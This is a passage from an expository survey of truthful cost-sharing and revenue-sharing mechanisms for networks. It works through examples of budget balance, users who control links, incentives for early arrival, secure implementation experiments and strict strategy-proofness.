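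In the water-pipe example, suppose Alice's value is 10,000 and George's is 3,500, and the organiser knows only that the surplus is 4,500. Under a simple VCG mechanism, the organiser sets the charges so that each user gains the reported surplus minus 2,250, and builds nothing if the reported surplus is below 2,250. Reporting truthfully is still a dominant strategy, because each user's gain rises and falls with the total welfare. Each gains 2,250, so Alice pays 7,750 and George pays 1,250, which covers the cost exactly.

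If the organiser only has to avoid a deficit, rather than balance the budget exactly, it needs to know only a range that contains the surplus. With n users, the range can run from r(n − 1)/n to r, for any positive r. With two users, it is therefore enough to know the surplus to within a factor of two. If the organiser knows that the surplus is between 3,000 and 6,000, it subtracts 3,000 instead of 2,250, and each user gains 1,500. Alice then pays 8,500 and George pays 2,000, so the organiser collects 1,500 more than the cost. With 100 users, the organiser would have to know the surplus to within 1%. Nakamura proved that strictly less precise information of this kind isn't enough, and that the organiser must know the exact surplus to balance the budget exactly.

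The organiser's information about the surplus has to come from something other than the users' reports. If the organiser underestimates the surplus and so subtracts too little, users still report truthfully, but the charges no longer cover the cost. Nakamura's example of two landowners settling a boundary dispute seems more promising than a large network, where nobody is likely to know the total surplus to within 1%.

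The mechanism also gives up some of the earlier guarantees. Users are guaranteed only to do at least as well as under the status quo, so in the example with a range Alice gains 500 less than she would with her own pipe. The organiser may have to pay someone who gets no service. If George's value were only 500, it would be efficient to connect Alice alone, which would give a surplus of 2,000. An organiser who knew this would charge Alice 9,000 and give George 1,000.

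### When users don't know which payment rule will apply

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) instead leaves users uncertain about which payment rule will apply when they report. The organiser publishes several payment rules in advance, along with a procedure for choosing among them that doesn't depend on the reports, and applies the procedure only after everyone has reported. The method relies on users judging a mechanism by the worst payment they might have to make.

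In Odahara's example, three bidders offer 9, 6 and 1 in a second-price auction. The first would normally pay 6, but the auctioneer isn't allowed to keep the money. Under one new rule, the first bidder pays 6 and each of the others receives 3. Under another, the first bidder gets the 6 back, so nobody pays anything. Both rules balance the budget, and each bidder's worst case across the two rules is the original payment. This is true whatever they bid, so a bidder who considers only the worst case has no new reason to lie.

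An organiser could use this method to return the extra 1,500 that the potential mechanism collected from Alice and George. One rule would give it all to Alice and the other would give it all to George. But this wouldn't make the mechanism efficient, because it wouldn't change how the organiser decides whom to serve. The method also can't fix the marginal-cost mechanism, because it requires the original charges to always cover the cost.

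The assumption about the users is also strong. If users know exactly how likely each rule is, Odahara's method can balance only mechanisms that were already balanced. It can also fail if they learn the probabilities from experience or insure themselves against an unfavourable rule. Even if users consider the worst case first, a false report may leave that case unchanged and improve the others, so a user who gives the others any weight may prefer to lie.

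## Users who control links

In the water-pipe example, the cheapest way to serve Alice is to continue the pipe from George's house, but George might not allow it. Users are often junctions in a network as well as customers, and each can refuse to let a pipe or cable run between its own site and a neighbour's. The organiser then has to ask users which links are available and how much they value the service. This creates a problem, because a user who cuts a link may pay less even though the total cost rises.

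### Bird's rule

In 1976, Charles Bird proposed a simple way to share the cost of a network. The organiser starts from the source and repeatedly adds the cheapest link to a user who isn't yet connected, a procedure known as Prim's algorithm. This builds the cheapest tree that connects everyone, and each user pays for the link that connected them. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2021), in *A review of cooperative rules and their associated algorithms*, recount that Bird proved these charges are in the core if a group that leaves can't run links through other users' sites.

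Suppose villages a, b and c want power from a station s. The possible links are s–a at a cost of 1, a–b at 3, b–c at 2 and a–c at 4. Under Bird's rule, a joins first and pays 1, then b joins through a and pays 3, and c joins through b and pays 2. If b cuts a–b, the cheapest tree is s–a, a–c and c–b. Village b then joins last and pays 2 instead of 3, while c pays 4 instead of 2 and the total cost rises from 6 to 7. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this network in *Cost Sharing under Private Valuation and Connection Control* to show that users can manipulate Bird's rule.

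An older criticism of Bird's rule is that a user can pay more when its own link becomes cheaper. *Cost Monotonicity, Consistency and Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (Dutta and Kar, 2003) gives an example in which users 1 and 2 can reach the source directly for 4 and 4.5, and a link between them costs 3. User 2 joins through user 1 and pays 3. If the cost of user 2's direct link falls to 3.5, user 2 joins first and pays 3.5. A rule is cost-monotonic if this never happens. Cutting a link has the same effect as making it too expensive to use, so under a cost-monotonic rule a user can't gain by cutting links as long as everyone still gets connected.

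The Shapley value is cost-monotonic but not always in the core. Dutta and Kar found a rule that has both properties. It builds the same tree as Bird's rule but assigns the costs differently. When a link is added, the organiser compares its cost with the cost carried over from earlier links. The user who joined just before pays the smaller amount, and the larger is carried forward. The last user to join pays whatever remains. In the village example, a pays 1, b pays 2 and c pays 3. If b cuts a–b, b's charge rises to 4.

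In capacity sharing, by contrast, no truthful rule always picks a core division. Dutta and Kar explain that the two properties are compatible for spanning trees because spanning-tree cost games are a much smaller class than cost games in general. However, their rule connects everyone, regardless of how much they value the service. For example, village c must pay 3 even if it values power at only 2.

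### Values and links together

Zhang and colleagues let users choose whether to connect. User i's private information, or type, is a pair θᵢ = (eᵢ, vᵢ), where eᵢ is the set of links that touch i and vᵢ is the value of service. The user reports a set of links e′ᵢ and any non-negative value v′ᵢ. The user can leave links out of e′ᵢ but can't invent new ones, much as owners can understate capacity but not overstate it. The organiser can use a link only if the users at both ends report it.

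If uᵢ is user i's value minus its charge when it gets service, and zero otherwise, the mechanism is truthful when

uᵢ(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ)

for every type θᵢ, every report θ′ᵢ that i could make, and all reports θ′₋ᵢ from the others. This covers users who lie about their value and cut links at the same time. Individual rationality requires uᵢ(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ) ≥ 0.

A user without service can still act as a relay, meaning that a line to another user runs through its site. The model assumes that relaying costs the user nothing. If relaying had a cost, a relay without service would want to cut its links under any mechanism that didn't compensate it.

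Since truthfulness, efficiency and budget balance conflict here too, Zhang and colleagues propose one mechanism that is efficient and another that balances the budget.

### The critical-value mechanism

The efficient mechanism is the marginal-cost mechanism applied to these networks, and Zhang and colleagues call its threshold prices critical values. To find user i's price, compare two amounts:

- B is the highest welfare of any plan that doesn't touch i.
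- A is the highest welfare that the other users can get from a plan that connects i, counting their values and the whole cost but not i's value.

Connecting i is efficient when vᵢ + A is at least B, so the threshold price is B − A, or zero if A is larger than B.

Suppose each village values power at 10. Without b, the best plan connects a and c at a cost of 5, so B = 20 − 5 = 15. Connecting all three costs 6, so A = 20 − 6 = 14, and b pays 1. Village c pays 2 by the same calculation. Village a pays nothing, because every plan runs through it. The organiser collects 3 and has to find the other 3 elsewhere.

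Cutting links never helps user i. The proof starts from the best plan when i's value doesn't count. If this plan runs through i, then i's price is already zero and can't fall. If it doesn't, cutting i's links leaves the plan intact, so B stays the same. Cutting can only remove plans that include i or raise their cost, so A can't rise and the price B − A can't fall. In the example, cutting a–b raises the cost of connecting all three villages to 7, which lowers A to 13 and doubles b's charge to 2.

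This also means that user i cannot gain by misreporting its value and withholding links at the same time, because it faces a threshold price whatever links it offers, and that price is lowest when it offers them all.

The mechanism also passes the stand-alone test. The organiser can always extend the best plan without i by adding i's cheapest route to the source, so A is at least B minus the cost of that route. User i therefore never pays more than that cost.

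However, the formula that Zhang and colleagues print for the critical value doesn't always give the threshold, because it computes the best plan without i using only the users who were selected along with i. Suppose user a can reach the source s through either i or j, and the links s–i, i–a, s–j and j–a cost 10 each. The values are 20 for a, 9 for i and 8 for j. The best plan serves a and i, for a welfare of 9. Under the formula, i pays nothing, because serving a alone produces no welfare. But serving a and j produces a welfare of 8, so i's true threshold is 8.

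The error gives j a reason to lie. If j reports 10, the organiser serves a and j, and the formula charges j nothing, so j gains 8. At the correct price, j would pay 9 for something it values at 8. Including all the other users in the comparison fixes the problem and matches the paper's description of the critical value as the minimum report that keeps a user selected.

The organiser may still recover none of the cost. The calculation is also slow, because the published algorithm goes through every possible set of users and must find the cheapest tree for each, including trees that run through relays.

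### The repeated-selection mechanism

The budget-balanced mechanism connects users in stages. At each stage, the organiser:

1. Finds the group of remaining users with the lowest cost per member, among the groups whose members all report at least that amount.
2. Connects the group and charges each member the cost per member.
3. Removes everyone whose reported value is below this price.
4. Lets later users build on the existing network without paying for it again.

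The process stops when no remaining group can pay for its connection. The price never falls from one stage to the next.

In Zhang and colleagues' example with five users, user b has the lowest cost per member at the start and pays 3 for its link to the source. User a then joins through b for 4. Users c, d and e then join as a group over three links that cost 15 in total, so each pays 5. The charges add up to 22, the cost of the whole network.

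In the village example, a joins first for 1. Connecting b alone would then cost 3, but connecting b and c together would cost 5, so they join as a pair for 2.5 each. If b cuts the link a–b, the pair has to connect through a–c, which costs 6, so b's charge rises to 3.

Removing users in the third step can reduce welfare, but it is needed to keep users truthful. Suppose c values power at 2.4, less than the 2.5 it would have to pay. Village b joins alone for 3, and the organiser removes c, although the link b–c costs only 2. If the organiser then offered c this link for 2, c could report 2.4 even if its true value were 10, and pay 2 instead of 2.5.

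The paper's proof of truthfulness has a gap. It relies on the claim that a user who isn't selected can't get selected by cutting links, because every group that contains this user becomes more expensive. But the user may be a relay for others, so cutting its links could change who joins at earlier stages. Dealing with lies about value first and then with cut links is easier.

Suppose user i offers all its links and reports a value high enough to accept any price. The mechanism selects i at some stage, at a price p. If i lowers its report but keeps it at p or above, nothing changes, because i wasn't in any earlier group and its report still covers the price of its own group. If i reports less than p, it can't join a group at that stage, because every group containing i costs at least p per member. The price at that stage is still at least p, so the organiser removes i. User i therefore faces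 a threshold price of p.

Now suppose i also cuts some links. When i reports a high value, no tree built before its own stage runs through i. If one did, i could have joined that tree's group at no extra cost, lowering the cost per member. Cutting therefore leaves the earlier trees intact and can only make other groups more expensive, so the earlier stages run as before. The price at the next stage is then at least p, and later prices are no lower. The threshold can't fall, so i gains nothing by cutting links, whether or not its true value is high enough for it to be selected.

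This proof needs two details that the published rule doesn't settle. The organiser must break ties between groups by a priority list fixed before anyone reports, and must make every link it has built free for later users. As written, the rule frees only links between two selected users or between a selected user and the source. Suppose the only route from the source s to user a runs through a relay r that doesn't want service. Link s–r costs 4 and link r–a costs 2, so a pays 6. User b can join through a for another 7. If b has to pay for the whole route again, b's charge is 13 instead of 7, and the organiser collects 19 for a network that costs 13.

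### Public budgets

The same research group also studied users whose willingness to pay is public, so they can hide only their links. In *Connection Incentives in Cost Sharing Mechanisms with Budgets*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) start with users who can afford any charge. The paper's average-marginal-cost mechanism charges Shapley shares, with a group's cost defined as the minimum cost of connecting its members, using other users as relays where that lowers the cost.

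Cutting links never lowers such a share. When i joins after the group S, it adds no cost if the cheapest tree for S already runs through i. Otherwise, it adds the difference between the cost of connecting S with i and the cost of connecting S without going through i. Cutting can raise the first cost but not the second. The argument holds for each order of arrival separately, so the organiser can also use a single random order. The first version of the work, *Cost Sharing for Connectivity with Budget* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), suggests this to save computation.

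The table compares the rules so far on the village network, where each village values power at 10.

| Rule | Charges to a, b and c | Charge to b after it cuts a–b |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Dutta and Kar | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Average marginal cost | 0.33, 2.33, 3.33 | 4.33 |
| Critical value | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Repeated selection | 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 3 |

Average marginal costs can exceed a user's budget. In the paper's main example, four users have budgets of 12, 9, 7 and 6, and the network costs 26. The mechanism would charge the users with budgets of 7 and 6 about 9.17 and 8.17, respectively.

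The saving-based mechanism instead divides the savings, which are the total budget minus the cost of the network. It grows the network from the source and connects a user only if the user's budget covers the link by which it joins. It then charges each user its budget minus its Shapley share of the savings. In the example, the savings are 34 − 26 = 8 and the shares are 4, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, so the users pay 8, 6, 6.5 and 5.5, all within their budgets.

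A user that makes it possible to connect others receives a share of their savings, so it has a reason to keep its links open. This share can be larger than the user's own budget. If each of the three villages has a budget of 10, village a receives about 6.17, which b and c pay in addition to the cost of the network.

The definition of truthfulness in this work compares charges only for users who get connected both with and without the cut. This seems harmless if a connection is worth a user's full budget, because nobody pays more than that and cutting links can't get an excluded user connected. The assumption that budgets are public matters more. If they were private, the user with a budget of 7 could report 6, still get connected, and pay 6 instead of 6.5.

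### Exchanging bandwidth

Users can also help each other by carrying traffic, without payments. In *Mechanism Design for Route Allocation in Multiple-commodity Network* (Liu, Liu and Tang, 2014), each user wants to download a file from a server and has a private limit on the total traffic that can pass through its computer. If A has a slow connection to its server but B has a fast connection to that server, B can download part of A's file and pass it on, while A does the same for B.

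The participation constraint is a stand-alone test that requires every user to get at least the speed of their direct connection. Liu and colleagues found that if each user can use only one route, even finding an allocation that meets the constraints is NP-complete, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. If traffic can be split over several routes, linear programming can find one quickly.

The extended abstract proposes two mechanisms. The first takes the users in a fixed order, maximises the first user's speed, fixes it, and then does the same for the next. The result is Pareto-optimal. The second minimises the longest download time. In both, no user can gain by under-reporting its capacity. The abstract only outlines the proof, which has to handle cases where a large understatement changes every route in the network.

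The choice between the two mechanisms can change users' speeds considerably. For example, suppose A and B each have a direct speed of 2, a capacity of 8 and a connection of 6 to the other's server, and their files are the same size. If A comes first, the first mechanism lets A use all of B's spare capacity, which gives A a speed of 8 and leaves B with 2. B has no reason to refuse but gains nothing. The second mechanism gives each of them 5, including 3 through the other. If B reports a capacity of only 6, both speeds fall to 4.

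### Arriving early

Users also control when they join. In Lim's model, agents could wait for others to go first, and refunds could remove the incentive to do so. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing*, study an organiser who has to divide the cost among the users present after each arrival, without knowing who will come later. They require three things:

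- A user's charge never rises when others arrive.
- A user never pays less by arriving later, if the others keep their order.
- A user's average charge over all orders of arrival is its Shapley value.

The last requirement is there for fairness, since the organiser could satisfy the other two by charging the whole cost to whoever came last.

If costs are submodular, the organiser can recalculate the Shapley shares after each arrival. These shares don't depend on the order of arrival, and they are cross-monotonic, so no customer's share rises when others join. Costs that aren't submodular are harder to share. Suppose a factory has enough spare capacity to serve either B or C, but needs a new machine costing 1 to serve A or to serve B and C together. If each customer pays the cost it adds on arrival, A pays 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, so it waits. If the factory instead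 recalculates Shapley shares, B's share rises from 0 to 1/6 when C joins A and B.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by rearranging the order of arrival into an "image order" and charging each user what it adds to the cost in that order. When the cost is always 0 or 1, only one user pays. The organiser places each newcomer in the image order as follows:

1. If there are positions where the newcomer would be the one who raises the cost from 0 to 1, use the earliest of them. The newcomer now pays.
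2. Otherwise, put the newcomer directly before the user who arrived just before it.

If the customers arrive in the order A, B, C, the image order starts with A, who pays. B would not pay in any position, so it goes before A. C then goes between B and A, where it raises the cost from 0 to 1, so C pays and A gets its money back. The table shows the results for all six orders.

| Order of arrival | Image order | Who pays |
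|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | C |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | B |
| B, A, C | C, A, B | A |
| C, A, B | B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A, B, C | A |
| C, B, A | A, C, B | A |

Each image order appears exactly once, so the average charges are the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Zhang and colleagues showed how to work out the order of arrival from the image order, which proves that each image order always appears exactly once. A now pays nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second or last.

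An earlier user's charge can't rise either. A newcomer could make an earlier user i the payer only by going ahead of i and raising the cost for the group up to and including i from 0 to 1. But then the newcomer would pay if it went directly after i, so the rule would have put it in a position where it pays.

For general costs, the organiser writes the cost as a weighted sum of costs that are 0 or 1, runs the mechanism on each and adds up the charges. This meets all three requirements if adding users to a group never lowers the cost of serving it, but the decomposition takes exponential time.

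The charges can also be very unequal. The water-pipe cost is the sum of 7,000 if anyone connects, 1,000 if Alice does and 1,000 if both do. If Alice comes last, she pays 9,000 and George pays nothing. If George comes last, he pays 8,000 and Alice pays 1,000. Averaged over the two orders, Alice pays the familiar 5,000 and George 4,000, but whoever comes last pays more than their own pipe would cost. The mechanism therefore fails the stand-alone test, although the paper calls its first requirement "online individual rationality". For a submodular cost like this one, recalculating the Shapley shares is clearly better.

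### Why sharing revenue is harder

The corresponding requirements for sharing revenue are that a player's payoff never falls as others arrive, no player gains by waiting, and average payoffs equal Shapley values. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gives an example in which no mechanism meets all three. The example is the same as the game on the network where unit edges 1 and 2 both feed unit edge 3.

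The organiser doesn't know who will come, so average payoffs must equal the Shapley values for smaller groups too. If only owners 1 and 3 come, owner 3's payoffs over the two possible orders must average 1/2, so they add up to 1. The same is true if only owners 2 and 3 come. A later arrival can't change these payoffs, because the revenue of 1 has already been paid out and no payoff may fall. Owner 3's payoffs therefore add up to 2 over the four orders in which it isn't last. Its Shapley value is 2/3, so its payoffs over all six orders must add up to 4, and it must get 1 each time it comes last. But then it must also get at least 1 when it comes earlier, which would make the total 6 instead of 4.

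In *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) give up the Shapley averages instead. Their rules reward every newcomer who adds value and give part of the gain to earlier arrivals who are essential to the group's current value. Players still have no reason to delay joining, and some of the rules are quick to compute.

These rules don't guarantee owners their stand-alone values, and doing so can conflict with rewarding earlier arrivals. If two owners each have a separate edge from source to sink, the second to arrive adds exactly what it could earn alone, so paying it that amount leaves nothing to share with the first. Aziz and colleagues suggest paying each newcomer its stand-alone value first and letting earlier arrivals share only in what it adds beyond that. This works whenever newcomers add at least their stand-alone value, as they always do in max-flow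 games.

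## Strict incentives

A mechanism can be truthful without giving agents a positive reason to tell the truth. For example, if the threshold price is 7,000, George pays the same for his pipe whether he reports his true value of 7,500 or claims 7,100 or 9,000. Under some mechanisms, such lies change what other people pay.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

An incentive can be strict in at least three ways:

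- Under strict DSIC, truth is strictly better than every other report, whatever the others report.
- Under strong individual rationality (SIR), every owner gets at least its stand-alone value, and gets a positive payoff if its edge adds value to at least one coalition.
- Under a strictly rising payoff, an owner always gets more by reporting more.

SIR compares joining with staying out, so it doesn't imply strict DSIC. Suppose the organiser divides the revenue of the four-edge network equally among the owners. Everyone gets something as long as any oil flows, which satisfies SIR. But if edge 1 has capacity 2 and the others have capacity 1, owner 1 gets 0.5 whether it reports 1 or 2. Strict DSIC doesn't imply SIR either. If the organiser pays the owner of a source-to-sink edge its reported capacity minus a fixed fee of 1, the owner gets less by understating its capacity, but an owner with capacity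 0.5 would lose 0.5 by joining.

Strict DSIC and a strictly rising payoff are equivalent if owners can only understate and carrying flow is free, but not otherwise. If owners can exaggerate, they gain by doing so when the payoff is strictly rising. If carrying flow is costly, truthful reporting can be strictly best even though the payoff doesn't keep rising, as in the earlier example with congestion costs.

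### Bad equilibria of truthful mechanisms

Suppose Ben values a slot on a shared line at 10 and Cora values it at 6, and the organiser sells it in a second-price auction. Ben bids 0 and Cora bids 12, so Cora wins and pays nothing. Ben could win only by bidding more than 12, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to him. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the slot goes to the person who values it less. Cora's bid would lose her money if Ben bid 11, but it does her no harm when he bids 0. Escudé and Sinander (2018), in *Strict Strategy-Proofness*, give the general version, in which one bidder always bids more than anyone could value the item and all the others bid zero.

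The same thing can happen with Shapley cost shares. Suppose Alice values water at 6,000 and George values it at 5,000. If they report truthfully, both get water, and Alice pays 5,000 and George 4,000. If both report zero, nobody gets water, and neither can gain by changing their report alone, because a pipe for one person costs at least 7,000. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure implementation"), note that other well-known truthful rules, including the uniform rule, also have bad equilibria.

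*Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) requires more than DSIC. A mechanism is secure if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium produces the intended outcome. Strict DSIC is sufficient for security because an agent with a strictly dominant report makes that report in every Nash equilibrium.

### What people do when lies are free

Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure implementation experiments*, tested whether security matters in practice. They ran four sessions of 20 people each, two in Tokyo and two at Purdue University in the United States. People played in pairs with changing partners, and each saw only a table of payoffs, to avoid confusion over complicated rules.

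Two of the sessions used the pivotal mechanism, a version of VCG for deciding whether a project goes ahead. One person would lose 6 from the project and the other would gain 8, so it should go ahead. The mechanism approves the project if the reported net values add up to at least zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the other person's loss from that change. Of the 625 possible pairs of choices in the payoff table, 327 were Nash equilibria, and the project didn't go ahead in 165 of those equilibria.

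The other two sessions used a secure mechanism. The two people had favourite levels of a public good, 12 and 17, and the organiser provided the average of the levels they reported. Transfers between the organiser and the participants then made the first person's payoff

−[(r₁ − 12)² + (r₂ − 12)²]/2,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reports. A lie of d units therefore costs d²/2, whatever the other person reports. Truth is strictly dominant in this formula, though not quite in the experiment, because the table contained whole numbers and a lie of one unit could cost nothing after rounding. Larger lies always cost something, and the table had only one Nash equilibrium.

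Saijo and Yamato, two of the experimenters, report the results in the first two rows below. The third row comes from a later experiment by Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*.

| Experiment | Pairs observed | Both chose a dominant strategy | Other Nash equilibria | Bad equilibria among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues, pivotal | 180 | 90 (50%) | 61 | 1 |
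| Cason and colleagues, secure | 180 | 146 (81%) | None possible | None possible |
| Homma and colleagues, pivotal | 400 | 242 (61%) | 128 | 0 |

People clearly chose dominant strategies more often under the secure mechanism. But bad equilibria explain little of the trouble with the pivotal one. The project failed in 30 of the 180 pairs, and 29 of those pairs weren't in equilibrium. The mechanisms also differ in how lying affects payoffs, as well as in their equilibria. Under the pivotal mechanism most lies don't lower the liar's payoff, whereas under the secure one nearly all do, so people may simply have noticed the loss. The pivotal mechanism even gave people some reason to lie, since the organiser kept the taxes. At one bad equilibrium the pair earned 476 points together, against 420 when both were truthful.

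Homma and colleagues used the same kind of payoff table, but they also showed participants their partners' payoffs and didn't include a secure mechanism, so their experiment only partly replicates the original. It had 96 bad equilibria, and nobody ended up in any of them. They also tried a simple voluntary collection, in which telling the truth isn't a dominant strategy. Participants earned more from it because it wasted no taxes. The working paper found that the pivotal mechanism got the project approved significantly more often, but the published version no longer finds a significant difference.

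Experiments that give people payoff tables probably overstate how often they would report truthfully without them. Homma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fewer than 10% of reports were truthful when people saw only the rules of the pivotal mechanism, and another in which adding a payoff table raised the rate from 16% to 47%. Experiments also support the earlier point that truth is easier to recognise as the best strategy in an ascending auction than in a sealed-bid one. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), people in an experiment by Kagel and colleagues quickly recognised this strategy in the ascending auction, and the price equalled the second-highest value in 76% of cases.

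### Which free lies do harm

Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, try to separate equilibria that might occur in practice from those that exist only in theory. They assume that people choose reports with higher average payoffs more often, and keep only the equilibria that such behaviour can approach. This excludes the equilibrium in which Cora wins the auction with a bid of 12. More generally, they report that none of the remaining equilibria gives the item to the wrong bidder, but some have the wrong price.

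The price can be wrong because a losing bidder may be able to raise or lower it without changing their own payoff. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change the outcome without changing their own payoff. Velez and Brown proved that a direct mechanism has only good equilibria, in their sense, for every possible set of shared beliefs exactly when it is strategy-proof and non-bossy. The uniform rule meets both conditions, but the second-price auction does not. The auction still has only good equilibria if each bidder thinks that every combination of the others' values is possible, because a careless bid might then reduce the bidder's own payoff.

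They reanalysed an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues (2007) in which people bid with the same values under two conditions. When bidders knew only their own values, 68% of bids were truthful and the average price was 56.3, almost exactly the average second-highest value of 56.5. When they knew everyone's values, 51% were truthful and the average price rose to 60.7 because losing bidders had bid too high, apparently out of spite. The winner's value still averaged 95% of the highest value, compared with 98% when bidders knew only their own values.

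The marginal-cost mechanism allows the same behaviour. If Alice and George both value water at 10,000, Alice pays 2,000 and George pays 1,000. George could report only 3,500, which would leave his own charge at 1,000 but raise Alice's to 5,500. Under a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares, George's report changes the final group only if it crosses his threshold, so he can affect Alice without loss to himself only if his value exactly equals his price.

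### When truth is strictly best

Escudé and Sinander worked out exactly which mechanisms are strictly DSIC. Take a user who values a full unit of service at t, and fix the others' reports. A report of r brings the user x(r) units of service, or service with probability x(r), at an expected charge of p(r). The user's payoff is then t·x(r) − p(r). Truth is strictly dominant if and only if, for every list of the others' reports, x rises strictly with the user's report and the charge is

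p(t) = p(0) + t·x(t) − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

This is the payment formula for private costs adapted to users, who get more service when they report a higher value. To prove the theorem, use the formula to calculate what a user with value t loses by reporting r. Truth gives the user

∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds − p(0),

and the lie gives

(t − r)·x(r) + ∫₀ʳ x(s) ds − p(0).

The difference is

∫ᵣᵗ [x(s) − x(r)] ds.

If x is strictly increasing, this loss is positive for every false report. When r is below t, x(s) exceeds x(r) for s between them. When r is above t, x(s) is smaller than x(r), but the integral runs from r down to t, so the loss is again positive.

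Conversely, a strictly DSIC mechanism is also DSIC, so x never falls and the charges must follow the formula. If x were not strictly increasing, it would be constant on some interval [r, t] with r < t. The loss from reporting r instead of t would then be zero, which strict DSIC rules out.

Threshold prices can therefore never give strict incentives. x is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so it is constant except at a single jump. The same is true of any mechanism that either serves a user or doesn't, without a lottery. The theorem also covers more general preferences, provided users with a higher t always gain more from an increase in x. The secure mechanism in the experiment is an example, since the average of the reports changes whenever any report does.

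### A small lottery

Escudé and Sinander show that a lottery can make any truthful mechanism of this kind strict. With a small probability δ, they ignore the original allocation and instead give the good to a random user, with chances proportional to the reported values. A higher report then always raises a user's chance of getting the good, so x rises strictly, and they adjust the charges to match. A small enough δ keeps every allocation and charge as close as desired to the original.

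Their lottery has a small flaw when everyone else reports zero. A user who reports any positive value then gets the good with certainty, so a higher report doesn't raise the chance. Other lotteries avoid this. With n users and values between 0 and 1, user i can get the good with chance tᵢ/n, where tᵢ is the user's report, though this sometimes leaves the good unassigned. If someone must get it, the chance can be (1 + tᵢ − aᵢ)/n, where aᵢ is the average of the others' reports. These chances add up to 1 and always rise with the user's own report, so the result still holds.

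Suppose George is the only user, his pipe costs 7,000 and his value is between 0 and 10,000. The organiser usually charges the threshold price of 7,000. But with a probability of 1%, it draws a price at random between 0 and 10,000 and connects George at that price if he reported at least that much. George's true value is 7,500. If he reports 8,500, a random price has a one-in-ten chance of falling between 7,500 and 8,500, in which case he pays on average 500 more than the pipe is worth to him. His expected loss from the lie is therefore 50 when the organiser uses the random price, and 0.50 overall.

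An expected loss of 0.50 on a pipe worth 7,500 is unlikely to persuade anyone. A larger δ makes the incentive stronger, but even if the mechanism always used the random price, a lie of 1,000 would cost George only 50 on average. The lottery also creates a deficit. When the organiser uses it, it connects George three times out of four, at an average price of 3,750 for a pipe that costs 7,000. With δ = 1%, the expected deficit is only about 24, but an organiser who needs exact budget balance can't accept it.

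### A positive payoff for every useful edge

SIR is easier to achieve when owners share revenue. For the Shapley value, we already know that no owner gets less than its stand-alone value. An owner's contribution to a group is never negative, and every group has a positive weight in the average, so an owner that makes a positive contribution to even one group gets a positive payoff.

For the minimal-cut mechanism, owners of source-to-sink edges get their stand-alone values. Every other owner needs to belong to at least one minimal cut. Huang and colleagues infer this from their assumption that every edge lies on a path from source to sink. To show it, we choose a path through edge i that visits no node twice, and start with a set containing edge i and every edge outside the path. Removing this set leaves only the rest of the path, which doesn't connect source to sink, so the set is a cut.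 We then drop unnecessary edges one at a time until the set is a minimal cut. Edge i stays, since dropping it would reopen the path.

If owner i's reported capacity adds value to some coalition, the flow through the network without source-to-sink edges and owner i's fraction of this cut are both positive. Owner i's payoff is therefore positive.

No rule that always picks a core division satisfies SIR. In the four-edge network with capacities (2, 1, 1, 1), such a rule must pay owner 1 nothing, although owner 1 would add a unit to owner 3's coalition. The failure doesn't depend on misreporting. Where unit edges 1 and 2 both feed unit edge 3, even a truthful core rule gives owners 1 and 2 no reason to take part, and if neither does, the revenue is zero.

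SIR requires a positive payoff but sets no minimum size for it. If nine unit edges feed a single unit edge, each of the nine owners has a Shapley value of 1/90, because in a random ordering of the ten owners, each adds value only when the owner of the single edge comes first and they come second. An owner who has to pay even a small cost to join might still stay out.

### Rewards for useless capacity

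Owners who can only understate their capacity have a strict incentive to report it truthfully if every extra unit they report increases their payoff. In the four-edge network, suppose the three edges other than owner 1's each have capacity 1. The maximum flow is 2 for every report in the table, but the payments to owner 1 are very different.

| Owner 1 reports | Shapley value | Minimal-cut mechanism | In proportion to all capacities |
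|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.54 |

The Shapley payoff stops rising at a capacity of 2, where it is 7/12, because no group can use a third unit. Huang and colleagues, following Shapley, define an edge's critical value as the capacity beyond which it can't increase the flow. Edge 1's critical value is 1 in the whole network but 2 if owner 2 is missing, so the second unit is a useful backup.

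An owner with capacity 3 can report 2 without losing anything, but this lie is harmless to the other owners. A higher report never lowers any group's value, so if an owner's Shapley payoff stays the same when their report changes, every group's value must stay the same too. The other owners' payoffs are then also unchanged, so the Shapley mechanism is non-bossy.

Under the minimal-cut mechanism, each of the two cuts gets 1, and owner 1's payoff is c/(c + 1) at any capacity c of at least 1. This payoff rises towards 1 as c grows, and is 5/6 at capacity 5. The extra money comes from owner 2, whose payoff falls to 1/6 even though edge 2 and the flow have not changed.

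Any strict rule has to reward the third unit, so it can't depend only on coalition values. If revenue is fixed, the money for that reward has to come from someone else.

This could lead owners to waste money on capacity. Suppose each unit costs 0.05 to build and edges 3 and 4 stay at 1. The network then needs only 2 units in total from owners 1 and 2. Under the minimal-cut mechanism, they each build 5 units in equilibrium and get 0.5, the same as they would have got with 1 unit each. Under the Shapley value, they each build 2 units.

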